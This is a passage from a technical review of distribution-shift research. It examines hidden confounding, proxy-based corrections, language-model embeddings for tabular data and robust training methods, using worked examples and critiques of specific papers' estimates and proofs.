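Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's finding to hidden confounding. In their view, features that don't cause the outcome can still carry information about a hidden variable that does, so including them helps when that variable shifts. They tested this on eight of the same datasets with the same three feature sets, so their results don't come from an independent sample of tasks.

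They compared five methods. The first two are XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, and an ordinary neural network. The other three are meant to handle differences between populations. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for internal features for which the same classifier is best in every training population. VREx penalizes differences in average loss between training populations, and Group DRO minimizes the loss in the group where it is highest.

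| Average accuracy | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, source | 81.24% | 84.84% | 85.22% |
| XGBoost, target | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network, target | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO, target | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM, target | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREx, target | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

For XGBoost, the arguably causal features raised accuracy by 6.8 points in the target and 3.6 in the source, so the source-to-target drop shrank from 11.3 points to 8.1. That fits the idea that some of these features account for part of the shift. But the remaining features, the non-causal ones that the confounding explanation is mainly about, raised accuracy by only 0.3 points in the target and 0.4 in the source, leaving a drop of 8.2 points.

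Three of the five methods even did slightly worse in the target when given all features than when given only the arguably causal ones. Poor training could be the cause, because Reddy and colleagues averaged each method's results over five random choices of settings instead of using the best choice. Nastl and Hardt, who tuned their models, found no such loss.

Reddy and colleagues also checked how the conditional-shift term changed as they added features, using a sign-consistency measure. Its formula compares each smaller feature set with each larger one, on both training and test data, and counts how often a term moves in the helpful direction, which is down for the conditional-shift term. They describe the measure as how often a term moves in that direction when accuracy improves, but the formula doesn't include accuracy.

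XGBoost scored 0.89 on this measure. The published scores fit an analysis of six datasets, which would give 36 comparisons, so the estimated term probably fell in 32 of them. This is the most direct evidence from many datasets that adding features reduces outcome-conditional shift, but it has several weaknesses:

- It ignores size, so a tiny fall counts as much as a large one.
- The comparisons overlap. If the term falls from the causal to the arguably causal features, and again from those to all features, it must also fall from the causal features to all features.
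- The scores for all five methods lie between 0.89 and 0.94. The highest belongs to Group DRO, although its average accuracy in the target fell when it got all features.
- The term can fall just because extra features identify which population a person belongs to, as in the earlier example with postcodes.

In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, a hidden variable affects both the recorded feature and the outcome. As the researchers added proxies for it, the conditional-shift term and the model's error fell, and covariate shift grew. Because they built the data this way, the simulation shows that the mechanism works when the hidden-variable account is true, but not how often real datasets have this structure.

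One simulation result is also hard to reconcile with their theory. They report that the shift in the features given the outcome, I(X; E | Y), stayed at zero throughout, and they attribute this to the simplicity of the problem. But under Proposition 4.3, their claim about informative features, adding such features should also make this quantity strictly larger.

### Estimates above the possible maximum

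The sign-consistency scores are only as good as the estimates behind them. The published conditional-shift term for food stamps, as explained earlier, is above the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no outcome and contradicts Reddy and colleagues' other estimates. Repeating that check for all eight datasets gives these values, in bits:

| Dataset | Published term | Term implied by the other estimates |
|---|---|---|
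| Diabetes | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Food stamps | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Hospital readmission | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Unemployment | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Public health coverage | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Hypertension | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A term above 2 bits would require an outcome with at least five possible values, but the diabetes outcome, which has the highest estimate, has only two (whether or not a person has a diagnosis). Switching to other units, such as nats, would not resolve this, because the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 0.69 in nats, which use natural logarithms.

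The error also varies across datasets, so an analyst can't correct it by subtracting a constant. Among the seven datasets with values near 2, public coverage and hypertension have the lowest published terms but the highest implied terms. Ranking the datasets by the published column may therefore put them in the wrong order.

Reddy and colleagues used a toolbox that estimates entropy without assuming a particular distribution. Many such estimators measure distances between neighbouring data points, which works better for continuous data than for binary data. That might explain the impossible values, but confirming it would require checking the code. The implied values come from the same toolbox, so they may also be wrong, but they do show that the published estimates are inconsistent.

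Reddy and colleagues report that sample size made little difference to their measurements, but that check can't detect a bias that stays the same across sample sizes either. If the bias changes as the feature set grows, the term could appear to fall even when the real shift has not changed.

### Finding every kind of shift at once

Reddy and colleagues found changes in P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) in all eight datasets, which they take to indicate hidden confounding. A shift in a hidden confounder can change all four, but so can separate changes in a recorded feature and in a mechanism.

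Take the earlier example in which the graduate share rises from 30% to 70% while employment is 10 points lower at each level of schooling, and suppose the dataset records schooling. All four distributions then differ between the populations:

- P(X) changes because there are more graduates.
- P(Y | X) changes because employment is lower at each level of schooling.
- P(Y) changes because overall employment rises from 38% to 52%.
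- P(X | Y) changes because the graduate share among people with jobs rises from 63% to 94%.

No confounder has shifted in this example. Statistical significance adds little here, because samples of 40,000 records can reveal very small differences, and any two real populations probably differ somewhat in all four respects.

Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to list possible confounders. They didn't measure any of the suggested variables to test whether it accounted for a shift.

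### Proposition 4.2

Reddy and colleagues also offer a theoretical result about models under hidden confounding. Write Ŷ for a model's prediction. Proposition 4.2 applies when a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and when either the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. In terms of the original features, it states that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

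The left side measures how much the predictions reveal about the outcome in the pooled data. The first term on the right measures how informative the features are within a single population, on average. The second measures the information about the outcome that the features contain but the predictions miss. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn the relationships specific to each population, instead of only those that all populations share.

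For any model that bases its predictions only on X, the exact equation has two more terms:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)

Proposition 4.2 is therefore true only if the last two terms cancel, which happens when knowing a person's population is exactly as informative about their outcome before we see their features as after.

To show this for features that cause the outcome, Reddy and colleagues read two inequalities off a causal diagram:

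I(X; E | Y) ≥ I(X; E)
I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | X)

They justify the first by saying that Y is a common effect of the features and the hidden variable, so conditioning on it creates an extra association between X and E. They justify the second by saying that conditioning on X blocks part of the connection between Y and E. But the chain rule gives

I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E) = I(Y; E | X) − I(Y; E)

The first inequality requires the left side to be zero or more, and the second requires the right side to be zero or less. The two can hold together only if both sides are zero, which is the condition the proof was supposed to establish. When the outcome causes the features, Reddy and colleagues reverse both inequalities, and the same problem arises.

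The proposition can fail when the outcome nearly copies a feature. Let X be whether someone had a job last month and Y whether they have one this month, with schooling as a hidden influence on both. Suppose 20% of people in the source and 80% in the target had jobs last month. Suppose also, to start with the limiting case, that nobody's status has changed since then.

In an equal pool of the two populations, half the people have jobs, so the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Knowing a person's population reduces this to 0.722 bits, so I(Y; E) is 0.278. Given last month's status, knowing the population doesn't reduce the uncertainty any further, so I(Y; E | X) is zero. By symmetry, I(X; E) is 0.278 and I(X; E | Y) is zero. The first inequality would therefore require zero to be at least 0.278.

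A model that predicts this month's status from last month's is always right, so its predictions provide the full 1 bit, but Proposition 4.2 gives only 0.722 bits. If schooling changed the job status of 1% of people between the two months, each of these quantities would change by less than 0.1 bits, and the first inequality would still fail.

The proof fails because a causal diagram shows which variables can be associated, but not how strongly. Conditioning on a common effect can create an association between two variables that had none. When they are already associated, as X and E are here, conditioning can also weaken or remove the association.

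The formula could still be roughly right for some datasets. In seven of the eight that Reddy and colleagues examined, their estimates of I(X; E | Y) and I(X; E) differ by no more than about 0.02 bits. The exception is hypertension, where the estimates are 0.090 and 0.037 bits. But hidden confounding doesn't imply that the two quantities are nearly equal, as the job example shows.

Reddy and colleagues also report that the right side of their formula was higher for more accurate methods. When the formula is roughly right, that side approximates how informative a model's predictions are about the outcome. We would expect that to rise with accuracy whether or not the data contained a hidden confounder.

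### The same experiment at many sites

Evidence also comes from studies in which many laboratories repeat the same experiment. The laboratories follow one procedure and measure the outcome the same way, so when their results differ, a change in how the outcome is defined is a less likely explanation.

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) analyses 680 such studies at 65 sites, from two large social science projects. Most estimate the average effect of an experimental treatment. One experiment, for example, tests whether describing the same options as gains or as losses changes people's choices. The recorded features include participants' age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

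For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used the results at the first to predict the estimate at the second, without using the second site's outcomes. They calculated 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the actual estimate 95% of the time. Intervals calculated by allowing for sampling error but treating the populations as identical contained it too rarely. So did intervals that were also adjusted for differences in the recorded features. The sites therefore seem to differ in ways these features don't capture. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding from welfare-to-work experiments, where changes in recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

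They then standardized the measures of the two kinds of shift and compared their sizes. The result of such a comparison depends on the scale. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the recorded features explain 4% of the variance. The part of the score that the features predict has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the rest has one of 9.8. If each part differs between two sites by a tenth of its own standard deviation, the predicted part contributes 0.2 points to the difference in average scores and the rest contributes 0.98. Outcome-conditional shift is then about five times as large in points, but the two are equal after standardization.

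Jin and colleagues found that outcome-conditional shift was often smaller than covariate shift, a pattern that became clear only after they standardized the measures. This is compatible with their finding that adjusting for recorded features was not enough. If those features explain little of the outcome, as in the test-score example, they can shift more than everything else and still account for little of the difference between sites.

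Covariate shift was still useful for judging how large the unobserved shift in outcomes given the features might be. Jin and colleagues built intervals by assuming that this shift is no stronger than covariate shift on the standardized scale. These intervals contained the actual estimates often enough and were substantially shorter than intervals based on the worst possible shift.

This predicts the size of the unobserved shift but not its direction, so a researcher can use it to decide how wide an interval should be, but not whether to raise or lower the estimate. Jin and colleagues discuss an analysis of another replication project, in which estimates adjusted for recorded features were right on average across sites. Estimates can be right on average even when each one is far off, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the estimate is 10 points too high at one site and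 10 points too low at another, the average error is zero.

### Why the two shifts might be linked

If hidden variables cause outcome-conditional shift, we would expect it to be linked to covariate shift. Suppose people at two sites differ in a hundred traits, and researchers record five of them. If the five differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, the other 95 probably differ by similar amounts. Suppose also that a treatment's effect is 5 points larger for each standard deviation of patience, one of the unrecorded traits. The effect at the second site would then differ by about 1 point, but the researchers couldn't tell in which direction.

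Jin and colleagues use a model with similar logic, in which the difference between two populations is the sum of many small random changes that favour no particular direction, and researchers assign treatment the same way in both. Under these assumptions, outcome-conditional shift should be smaller than covariate shift on the standardized scale, which is what they observed.

Differences between sites in how people's traits affect their responses could produce the same link. Sites whose participants differ more in age, education and politics may also be in different countries, where people read the materials in another language or understand the task differently. Two people with the same traits, recorded or not, could then respond differently because of where they took part.

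Sampling error can also make the two measures rise and fall together. The averages of a trait in two samples of 50 people from the same population typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 for two samples of 500. Pairs of small studies would therefore tend to show larger shifts of both kinds even if the populations were identical. But sampling error can't be the whole explanation, because the intervals that allowed for it still missed too many of the actual estimates.

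Jin and colleagues describe their finding as a shift in "unobserved variables", which include the outcomes at a new site because those are unobserved when they predict results there. A change in how people with the same traits respond would therefore appear in their analysis as an unobserved shift, just as a change in patience would, so the finding is not direct support for hidden variables.

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording more traits at each site and checking whether the difference in treatment effects shrinks among comparable participants. They could also hide one recorded trait at a time in the existing data, as Cai and colleagues did with education, and measure how much outcome-conditional shift increases. Comparing only sites that share a country and a language would reduce the most obvious differences in mechanism.

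Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these projects, where researchers try to keep everything the same and differences arise by accident. They exclude deliberate differences, such as one site recruiting students and another middle-aged people, or someone changing the materials. US states don't try to match one another. Even when two states' residents have nearly identical recorded features, a different eligibility rule or price level in one state can push outcomes in the same direction for everyone there.

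## Standing in for the hidden variable with proxies and embeddings

Often nobody can measure the hidden variable, so it can't be added to the features. No dataset records suitability for work, for example, and a target state may have no schooling records. Some researchers have instead used a noisy proxy for the hidden variable to correct the predictions. Others have described each person in words to a language model, in the hope that its general knowledge will make up for the missing variable.

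### The latent-shift assumption

A proxy helps only if something stays fixed between the populations. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, assume that only the distribution of U changes. If V is any set of the recorded variables, then

Q(U) ≠ P(U), but Q(V | U) = P(V | U)

This is the latent-shift assumption. It is stronger than assuming a stable mechanism, because V includes the features. When groups A and B swapped graduate shares in the earlier example, the mechanism stayed stable, but the latent-shift assumption failed because group A made up 30% of graduates in the source and 70% in the target.

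In return, the assumption makes the shift much simpler to describe. The share of people with hidden value u, among those with features x, becomes

Q(u | x) ∝ P(u | x) · Q(u) / P(u)

Suppose graduates rise from 30% to 70% of the whole population. That one change determines how the share of graduates changes in every group. A group that was 50% graduates in the source is 84% graduates in the target, and a group that was 10% graduates is 38%.

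This formula is useful when U is hidden only in the target. A hospital might record patients' income while developing a model but not while using it. The source data then provide everything except the ratios Q(u)/P(u). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show how to estimate these ratios from the target's features. Their method works because each hidden group has the same mix of features in both populations.

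### Correcting with a noisy proxy

Now return to the group of people with identical records, of whom 38% have jobs in the source and 62% in the target. Nobody has recorded their schooling, but the data show whether each person has a profile on a professional networking site. In both populations, 90% of the group's graduates and 20% of its non-graduates have one. If g is the share of graduates, the share of people with a profile is

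0.90g + 0.20(1 − g) = 0.20 + 0.70g

In the target, 69% of the group have a profile, so the graduate share is (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.70. The expected employment rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, which is correct and required no employment data from the target.

It did use the employment rates of graduates and non-graduates, which an analyst without schooling data cannot observe. The analyst can estimate them from the proxy if, among people with the same schooling, having a profile is unrelated to having a job. In the source, 38% of the group have a job and 24.4% have both a job and a profile. If a is the share of the group who are graduates with jobs, then 0.90a + 0.20(0.38 − a) = 0.244, so a is 0.24. Graduates make up 30% of the group, so their employment rate is 0.24/0.30 = 80%.

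Simply adding the profile column to the features works much less well. In the source, 59.5% of people with a profile and 23.1% of those without one have jobs. Reweighting these rates to the target's 69% with profiles gives 48%, which closes only 10 points of the 24-point gap. The mix of people who have profiles differs between the two populations: 66% are graduates in the source and 91% in the target.

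When U and W have several values, the same calculation uses a matrix. Let M be the matrix P(W | U), with one column for each value of U. Then

Q(W | x) = M · Q(U | x), so Q(U | x) = M⁻¹ · Q(W | x)

M has an inverse if W and U have the same number of values and no column of M is a weighted sum of the others. If W has more values than U, a similar formula works. If W has fewer, different distributions of U can produce the same proxy data.

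A weak proxy can meet this condition and still be useless in practice. With 1,000 people from the target group, the margin of error on the 69% is about 3 points, and dividing by 0.70 makes it about 4 points on the graduate share. If 55% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates had profiles, the analyst would divide by the difference, 0.10, and the margin on the graduate share would be about 31 points.

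The proxy's relationship to U must also stay the same. Suppose the target group still had 30% graduates, but the site had become popular there and 60% of non-graduates had joined. Then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69% would have profiles, as before. The correction would predict 62% employment when the true rate was 38%, which is worse than leaving the model alone. Pearl and Bareinboim's example of language skill as a sign of age has the same problem.

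### When nobody knows the proxy's error rates

The calculation assumed that the analyst knew the 90% and 20% rates. A small study that records both schooling and profiles could provide them. Without one, a single source and a single proxy are generally not enough to determine the rates. For example, 41% of the source group would have profiles if 30% were graduates and the rates were 90% and 20%, but also if 50% were graduates, of whom 62% had profiles, and the rate for non-graduates was still 20%.

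*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) traces how statisticians have handled hidden variables when estimating causal effects. Early methods assumed that P(W | U), the distribution of the proxy given the hidden variable, was known. Kuroki and Pearl later showed that a second proxy can sometimes be used to recover this distribution.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues adapted that result to prediction. Besides the proxy, their method needs a "concept", a recorded variable that accounts for the whole relationship between features and outcome within each hidden group. In medicine, it might be a doctor's summary of an infection, which stands between the raw readings and the diagnosis. Among people with the same concept value, the hidden variable U is then the only link between the features and the proxy. The analyst tabulates features against proxy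 values twice, once for all of them and once for those with a particular outcome. Restricting the table to that outcome changes the sizes of the hidden groups in proportion to their outcome rates. Comparing the two tables through an eigendecomposition, which splits a matrix into separate components, recovers each hidden group's outcome rate and its chance of each proxy value.

The groups come out unlabelled, so the analyst would not know which one contains the graduates. That doesn't matter for prediction, because the formula sums over all the groups. The source data must include the features, concept, proxy and outcome, but the target data need only include the features. The analyst must know the number of hidden groups, and the groups must have different outcome rates.

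*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) uses a "bridge function" h(w) instead of recovering the hidden groups. The function gives each proxy value a number so that the average within every hidden group equals that group's outcome rate. In the graduate example, the numbers are 0.886 for people with a profile and 0.029 for those without. They average 0.80 among graduates and 0.20 among non-graduates, matching each group's employment rate, so their average in any mix of the two groups equals that mix's employment rate.

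With a second source, we can find this function without any schooling data. Suppose that in another state 55% of the same group have profiles and 50% have jobs, which is 14 and 12 points higher than in the first source. The share with profiles is another 14 points higher in the target, so the share with jobs should be another 12 points higher, or 62%. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues derive a general formula of this kind for causal effects.

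When the variables are discrete, Tsai and colleagues' method requires at least as many sources as U has values, and at least as many proxy values. The sources must also differ enough in their mixes of U. If the second state had 44.5% with profiles and 41% with jobs, it would lie on the same line, but a one-point error in its employment rate would change the target prediction by 8 points. If U is continuous, no finite number of sources is enough in general, though the error can shrink as sources are added.

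The method worked well on simulated data. In three tasks with several sources, it ranked a positive case above a negative one 88%, 93% and 86% of the time. An ordinary network trained on the pooled sources reached 80%, 89% and 85%, and one trained on outcomes from the target reached 94%, 94% and 89%.

A test on chest X-rays was less successful. Tsai and colleagues predicted whether an X-ray had no abnormal findings, after resampling the source data so that 10% of women and 90% of men had none. They varied the association with sex in the target and used patients' age as the proxy. With two sources, where 10% and 20% of women had no abnormal findings, the correction did not outperform similar models without it. They suggest that there were too few sources or that the sources were too alike.

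Using the radiologist's written report as the concept recovered much more of the lost performance. But the outcome label also came from that report. A hospital with reports for its target patients would already have something close to the outcomes, so this result is weak evidence about places where outcomes are missing.

### Doing without the proxy in the target

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither the concept nor a proxy in the target. The method trains a neural network on the source's features and proxy to estimate P(U | X) and P(W | U). It then trains a separate predictor for each value of U and reweights these predictors for the target. Several sources can replace the proxy, and only one of them needs outcomes.

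One proxy can be enough under an added assumption about the features. For every value of U, some combination of features must make that value more likely than not, with a probability of at least η. For example, if every surgeon in the source is a graduate, the share of surgeons with profiles is the missing profile rate for graduates, 90%. If the occupation with the highest share of graduates is only 80% graduates, its profile rate is 76%, and the analyst can't tell how far that is from the rate for graduates.

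The possible error in P(U | X) grows in proportion to (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is about 0.01 when η is 99%, 0.33 when it is 80% and 2 when it is 60%. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 100% as informative features accumulate, building on D'Amour and colleagues' work on lost overlap.

That argument also implies that the method helps most when some people's features reveal U and many other people's do not. If nearly everyone's features revealed their schooling, a change in the overall graduate share would hardly change the outcome given the features, leaving little to correct.

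### Proxies that merge hidden groups

All these methods need a proxy whose distribution differs for every value of U that matters. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues try to relax this requirement in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (March 2026). They group all values of U that produce the same distribution of the proxy, and call each group a latent equivalent class. If a networking profile is equally common among people with a bachelor's degree and people with a doctorate, those two levels of schooling form one class.

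The proxy can't separate people within a class, but the classes' shares can still vary between sources. Rahiminasab and colleagues claim that we can determine the target's outcomes given the features if there are enough sources with sufficiently different class mixes. Specifically, the table of class shares by source must have rank equal to the number of classes. This can require far fewer sources than separating every value of U.

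Their proof shows that every bridge function that fits the sources gives the same prediction in the target, but not that this prediction is right. In the earlier example, 20% of people with no qualification, 50% of those with a vocational one and 80% of graduates have jobs. Suppose the proxy reveals only who is a graduate, so the two lower levels form one class.

| | No qualification | Vocational | Graduate | Employed |
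|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Second source | 10% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Target | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

The two sources have different class shares, so they meet the rank condition. The target's graduate share lies halfway between theirs, so every bridge function that fits the sources predicts 57.5% employment. The actual rate is 50%, because people without qualifications make up more of the lower class in the target than in the sources. Rahiminasab and colleagues require the proxy to capture the differences in U that matter for the outcome, but their formal condition covers only the sources, and these two satisfy it. The prediction would be right if the mix within each class were the same in the target as in the sources, or if everyone in a class had the same chance of a job.

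The second part of their work is a method for choosing which proxy values to collect when each one costs money, for instance because an expert has to inspect every case. It starts with 35 cases from each source. In each round it requests proxies for the five additional cases where its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain, and it also gets the outcome for two of them. A budget of 60 proxy requests therefore also yields 24 outcomes.

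The table gives the mean squared errors at the largest shift tested. "Few labels" is an ordinary network trained on the source data and the same number of purchased outcomes, and "full pool" is a model given all the available target data.

| Data | Few labels | Tsai and colleagues | New method | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, four-level proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
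| Images of rotated shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Among the methods without the full pool, the new method had the lowest error at every shift except the smallest, where another method did slightly better on three of the five datasets. These results don't test the rank condition, because every comparison used two sources, and two sources cannot meet the condition when the proxy has four classes or, like the continuous proxies, infinitely many. The new method also had outcomes from the target, which the correction by Tsai and colleagues did not use, and those outcomes may account for much of its advantage.

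Rahiminasab and colleagues also tried the method of Prashant and colleagues on the four-level data, where it had an error of 0.473. That method requires some combination of features to reveal a hidden group, but no combination could, because Rahiminasab and colleagues had generated the features independently of U.

The infant-health and census tests used real features, but Rahiminasab and colleagues generated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome themselves. The census proxy, a "housing affordability score," is a cosine function of an invented variable plus noise. The tests therefore give no evidence about whether real proxies are good enough.

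### Describing each person to a language model

A language model offers a different kind of substitute, because its training text contains much about occupations, schooling and local economies. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested whether this knowledge helps keep predictions accurate when the relationship between the features and the outcome changes. They wrote each census record as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and included the name of the person's state. A language model turned this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from those numbers.

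They trained models on one state at a time and tested them on each of the others. The three tasks were to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult has moved home in the past year, and whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. The 51 sources (the states and Puerto Rico) had 50 targets each, which gave 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. They measured performance with macro F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and gives the two outcomes equal weight.

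Zeng and colleagues counted a pair as decided when the best method beat the second best by more than one point. The embedding network was the best method in 85% of the decided pairs for income, 78% for moving home and 45% for health insurance.

This way of counting favours a method that is unlike its competitors. The competitors included three kinds of gradient-boosted trees, which often perform similarly. If the trees scored 80, 79.8 and 79.5 and the embedding network scored 77, the trees would win, but the pair would not count because the trees' scores were so close. If the network scored 82 instead, the pair would count as a win for the network.

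Average scores avoid this problem. In the 500 pairs with the largest conditional-shift terms, using embeddings instead of the ordinary columns raised the score of the same type of network by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for moving home. The network with embeddings also beat XGBoost on both tasks. For health insurance, embeddings made the network worse.

Zeng and colleagues then trained the network further on 32 labelled cases from the target. The share of decided pairs it won rose to 86% for income, 86% for moving home and 56% for health insurance. On the insurance task, the average gain was 1.2 points across all pairs and 5.4 points across the 500 with the largest conditional-shift terms.

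Even the versions without this extra training used target outcomes, because the researchers chose every method's settings with another 32 labelled cases. When they instead used all 64 cases to choose settings, the network did clearly worse on moving home and health insurance, and slightly worse on income.

The network also received embeddings of longer descriptions of each state, either the economy section of its Wikipedia page or a summary by GPT-4. Without extra training, these descriptions improved results for income but worsened them for moving home. With extra training, they improved results for health insurance, where the Wikipedia text added 1.4 points on average, but still worsened them for moving home.

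### What could explain the gains

An embedding can't recover a variable that the record omits. It is computed only from X and the state's name, so everyone in the graduate example would get the same 4,096 numbers whether or not they had a degree. It may reflect that surgeons usually have degrees, but the occupation column already contained that information about U.

The state's name and description add information, but they are domain-level variables, so the network can't learn how to use them from one state's data. Replacing "California" with "Puerto Rico" will still change the embedding, and perhaps the prediction, in a direction that the training outcomes didn't determine. That may be why the descriptions helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

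Zeng and colleagues conjecture that prior knowledge in the embeddings narrows the gap between the source's and the target's outcomes. This can't happen if the state's name is left out and different records get different embeddings, because within each state the outcome given the embedding is then the same as the outcome given the record. If the name is included, no embedding occurs in both states, so there are no comparable cases in which to measure a conditional-shift term.

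The gains more likely come from embeddings making better use of the existing columns. A language model gives similar embeddings to "dentist" and "orthodontist", so a network can make a sensible prediction for an occupation that was rare in its training state. This helps with covariate shift, and with prediction in general, without involving a hidden variable. If this is the main reason for the gains, embeddings should improve predictions for new people in the training state about as much as for people in the target state, except where the target has many records unlike those in the training data.

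The 32 labelled cases provide direct evidence about outcomes in the target, which no embedding can. If all 32 came from the group with a 62% employment rate, a majority would have jobs about nine times in ten, enough to reverse the source model's prediction for that group. In practice they come from many different groups, so each case must also improve predictions for similar people, and embeddings may help by placing similar people close together. Target outcomes should also help most where the outcome given the features has changed most, which is the pattern on the insurance task. This would hold whether a hidden variable or a changed mechanism caused the shift.

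Randomly swapping the names of the target states would show whether the names contribute anything. State descriptions might be more useful to a network trained on many states at once, because the descriptions would then vary in the training data.

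## Choosing between new features, target labels and robust training

When a model fails in a new place, its owner can record more about each person, collect outcomes from the new place, or train the model differently on the existing data. The third option avoids the expense of collecting new data, but the lack of new data also limits what it can achieve.

### The limit on robust training

In the earlier group of people with identical records, 38% have jobs in the source and 62% in the target. A model trained on the source without schooling as a feature predicts that none of them has a job. For any rule that ignores schooling, the error rates in the two populations add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other. The larger of the two therefore can't be lower than 50%, which is the error rate in both populations if an analyst tosses a coin for each person.

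| Rule | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the source, no schooling | 38% | 62% |
| Best worst case, no schooling | 50% | 50% |
| Best for the target, no schooling | 62% | 38% |
| Uses schooling | 20% | 20% |

Robust training chooses among rules that use the recorded features X. It can move errors from one population to the other, but it can't supply information that X lacks.

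This limit applies to people with identical records. A real model covers many groups, and if it is too simple to fit them all, the training method determines which ones it fits well. Suppose an uneven version of a model is right for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, while an even version is right for 76% of both. If A makes up 90% of the source, ordinary training selects the uneven version because it is right 78% of the time overall. Robust training would select the even version, which is right 76% of the time in a target where B makes up 90%, compared with 62% for the uneven one.

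### What the robust methods assume

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the model f with the lowest loss in the worst population Q from a set B around the source:

min over f of [ max over Q in B of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)] ]

Robust training assumes that the true population lies inside the set of distributions it trains against, which *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes as a ball around the training data. The analyst has to decide how large the ball is and what may vary within it. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) contrasts versions that let the whole joint distribution change, which may be too cautious, with versions that change only P(X) and keep P(Y | X) fixed. The latter give no protection when a shift in a hidden variable changes P(Y | X).

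The radius of the ball can change which rule has the best worst case. If the analyst allows the group's employment rate to rise by up to 10 points from 38%, the best rule is still to predict that nobody has a job. If the analyst allows 13 points, the best rule is the coin toss. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a larger radius makes a model less sensitive to shift but imposes a regularization penalty, and there is no principled way to set the radius from the training data alone.

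DRO makes most sense when nobody knows where the model will be used, or nobody can collect the missing variable, but someone can say how far outcomes might move. In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) assume that, among people with the same features, a person's outcome can raise or lower their chance of entering the training sample by at most a factor of Γ relative to the average. Under that assumption, minimizing an adjusted loss on the sample gives the best robust rule. To cover the change from 38% to 62%, Γ must be at least 62/38, or about 1.63. The best rule for our group would still be the coin toss, but in a model with many groups the method would at least identify which ones call for caution.

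Another way to improve DRO is to choose a more realistic set of distributions. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces the ball with the covariate and outcome-conditional shifts that an analyst expects in the task. This makes the method less arbitrary, but the analyst needs some idea of what will change.

Invariant learning assumes that the training data come from several populations, and that some relationship between features and outcome is the same in all of them and in the target. It is designed to find that relationship and ignore the rest. It helps most when a feature's link to the outcome varies between populations. Suppose one feature predicts the outcome correctly for 75% of people everywhere, while another does so for 90% in one source, 80% in a second source and 10% in the target. A model trained on equal numbers from both sources would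 follow the second feature, because it is correct for 85% of the training data, and would then be correct for only 10% of people in the target. An invariant model would use the first feature and be correct for 75%.

But if the unstable feature never fell below 80%, ignoring it would lose at least five points in every population. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* makes the general point that predictors motivated by causality can be too conservative when shifts are limited in strength. Invariant learning also helps little when a hidden variable shifts. If one source has 30% graduates in our group and another has 70%, the outcome given X differs between them, so there is no invariant relationship in X to find.

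Liu and colleagues also raise the practical objections that many datasets don't record which population each case came from, and that the result depends heavily on how an analyst divides the data. They cite an earlier comparison in which carefully tuned ordinary training did better on average than methods of this kind.

### The 2023 benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms: three basic models, three tree ensembles, five versions of DRO, six methods for imbalanced data and five for fairness. They trained more than 86,000 configurations and chose each algorithm's settings using source data. The main comparison covered seven shifts, including one from California to Puerto Rico for predicting income and one from New York to Bogotá for predicting the length of taxi rides.

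No ranking of the algorithms held across the seven targets. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) was competitive on three and fell behind on the other four. The imbalance and fairness methods, which the researchers had built on XGBoost, did about as well as XGBoost itself. Tree ensembles did well on six of the seven targets, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tree ensembles may simply have fitted the source better.

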